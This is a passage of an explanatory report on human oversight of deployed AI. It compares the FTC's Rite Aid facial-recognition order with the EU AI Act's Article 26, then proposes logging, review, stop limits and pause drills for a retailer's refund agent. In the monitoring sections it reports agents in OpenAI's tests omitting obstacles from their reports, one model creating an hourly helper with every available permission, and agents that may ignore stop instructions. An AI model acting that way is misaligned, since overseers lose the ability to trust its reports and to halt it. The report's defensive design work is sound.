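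Such letters would find some mistakes but take considerable staff time. Suppose a chain has enrolled 1,000 people, 30 of them by mistake, and has contact details for 40% of the 1,000. It writes to those 400 people, of whom about 12 are innocent. If half of the innocent people reply, the chain can correct six enrolments. But if a quarter of the other 388 also deny the accusation, the chain has to investigate 103 disputes to find those six. At 20 minutes each, that is about 34 hours of work.

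By July 2020, most of Rite Aid's enrolments did not include a name, so letters would have reached few of the people on its list. A letter could also embarrass an innocent person if a relative opened it.

Signs at the entrance are much cheaper. If staff throw out a customer who has seen the sign, the customer can ask whether there was an alert, which makes the complaint more likely to reach someone who can check the watchlist. The FTC's order required signs that stated the system's purposes and the actions staff might take. None of the retailers compared complaints before and after putting up a sign, so it is unknown how many extra errors signs help uncover.

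### What the FTC and the EU require after launch

The EU's AI Act will apply to many more organisations than the FTC's order. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems.

| Subject | FTC order | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A qualified employee runs the monitoring programme | People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support oversee the system |
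| Training | At least once a year, including how to judge a match and how bias affects that judgement | Overseers need training, but the article sets no content or interval |
| Monitoring | Monthly review of the watchlist and yearly review of what staff did | Monitoring based on the instructions for use |
| Records | Any finding that an alert was wrong, and what staff did because of it | Automatic logs under the deployer's control, usually for at least six months |
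| Notice | Signs, plus individual notices on enrolment and when staff act | Deployers tell people if certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them |
| Complaints | Confirmation within seven days and an answer within another 30 | No complaints procedure |
| Stopping | Rite Aid must stop if it lacks sound evidence of accuracy, or cannot promptly remove a risk of substantial harm | The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk covered by the Act |

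The FTC's version is more useful for designing a procedure because it sets how often to check and how quickly to reply. It also requires the company to stop employees from using the system if they increase the risk to customers.

Article 26 may not require a retailer to suspend a system when staff make the mistake. The duty to suspend applies when using the system "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. If a manager receives a correct alert but confronts the wrong shopper, the retailer could argue that the manager did not follow the instructions, so it need not suspend the system. A regulator might reply that a system whose users keep making the same mistake is risky even with good instructions, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

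Deployers must also report a "serious incident" immediately, first to the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. According to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, such incidents include death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A system that mostly flagged innocent Black customers might qualify, even if a single wrongful ejection might not. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidelines that these reports allow authorities to take "timely corrective measures".

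Like the two-person rule, these duties do not apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026.

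Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services among the fields that the 2027 date covers. A shop's watchlist system probably falls under biometrics, but an agent that handles refunds for an ordinary online shop probably falls under none of these fields, so its deployer may have no duties under Article 26.

There is little evidence on whether either set of duties would work. Rite Aid closed its last shop before it could use facial recognition under the order, and Article 26 does not yet apply. In the inspector general's sample, American hospitals had recorded 15 harm events that they also had to report to the federal government or their state, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen events is a small number, but the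 result suggests that someone needs to check that required reports are sent.

### Monitoring the refund agent

The online retailer in the earlier examples can monitor its refund agent more closely than a shop can monitor its guards, because software can record every action. The system that connects the agent to orders, courier records and customer accounts, rather than the agent itself, should log each request and response and store them where the agent cannot alter them.

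The retailer's software can then automatically compare the agent's reports with the log. If the agent writes "delivery evidence reviewed" but the courier's photograph never loaded, the software blocks the freeze and sends the claim to an employee. In OpenAI's tests, some agents left such obstacles out of their reports, so this check is worth having from the first day.

#### Where to spend people's attention

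An employee who has to approve every request may soon stop checking them. The AI company Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code, on a practice task. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

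An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers also had no real files to lose. A retailer's employees might take more care with a customer's account, but they too would probably become less careful after dozens of routine approvals.

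People seem to be more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some rejections may be a matter of taste, so the figures don't prove people find more errors in plans, but they suggest that the retailer should ask its employees to review the agent's general approach, such as treating three missing parcels in a year as a sign of fraud.

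Employees should also concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's models, and an AI model judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share for refunds could be quite different.

If the refund agent takes ten actions on each of 10,000 claims, approving every action at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours a month. Checking the original records for all 189 proposed freezes would take about 95 hours and would probably protect customers much better. An employee can lift a freeze with one click, but that does not help a customer who could not order a birthday present in time, so the retailer should classify actions by their effect on the customer.

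Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. It has an obvious commercial interest, but its experiment supports the argument for routine actions. The argument is weaker for freezes, which are rare enough for an employee to investigate properly.

#### Limits, a tested pause and a clock

The retailer also needs stop rules for the agent. If the retailer expects about six proposed freezes a day, it could block any beyond 15 in a day until a manager has looked for a common cause. If freezes occurred independently at a steady rate, they would exceed that limit by chance only about once every three years. Real claims are less regular, especially after Christmas, so false alarms would be more common. But if a courier's fault marked 400 lost parcels as delivered, the rule would limit frozen accounts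 to 15 on the first day.

Repeated attempts to do something forbidden are another useful warning sign. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar rule could cut off the refund agent's access to accounts.

A pause should cut off the agent's access, because an agent may not follow an instruction to stop. It must also cut off any other agents or scheduled tasks the agent has started, since one of OpenAI's models set up a helper that ran every hour with every available permission. The retailer should practise the pause on an ordinary working day and measure how long it takes for all actions to stop and how many claims are left half finished.

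The practice should include the work that falls to employees during a pause. The agent handles about 330 claims a day. If employees can handle only 100 a day, a week's pause creates a backlog of about 1,600. Managers who expect that backlog will hesitate to pause the agent. Automatically paying claims under £30 during a pause could reduce the backlog, though some fraudulent claims would be paid.

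The retailer needs a deadline for reporting incidents that starts running before anyone is certain what happened. The data security section of the FTC's order is a useful model. It required Rite Aid's vendors to report unauthorised access to customer data within 72 hours of having "reason to believe" it had occurred. A similar clause for the refund agent could count the time from when anyone at the retailer or the vendor has reason to believe that the agent has wrongly frozen an account.

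The retailer could then allow one hour to stop further freezes and save the logs, 24 hours to restore the accounts, and 72 hours to tell the customers and any other organisation affected. These deadlines are judgements, and no study shows that 24 hours is better than 48. But without such deadlines, OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, and then sent the report to a public tip-off address. The retailer should keep a list of direct contacts at its vendor, its couriers and its regulator, and send each a test message every few months to see who replies.
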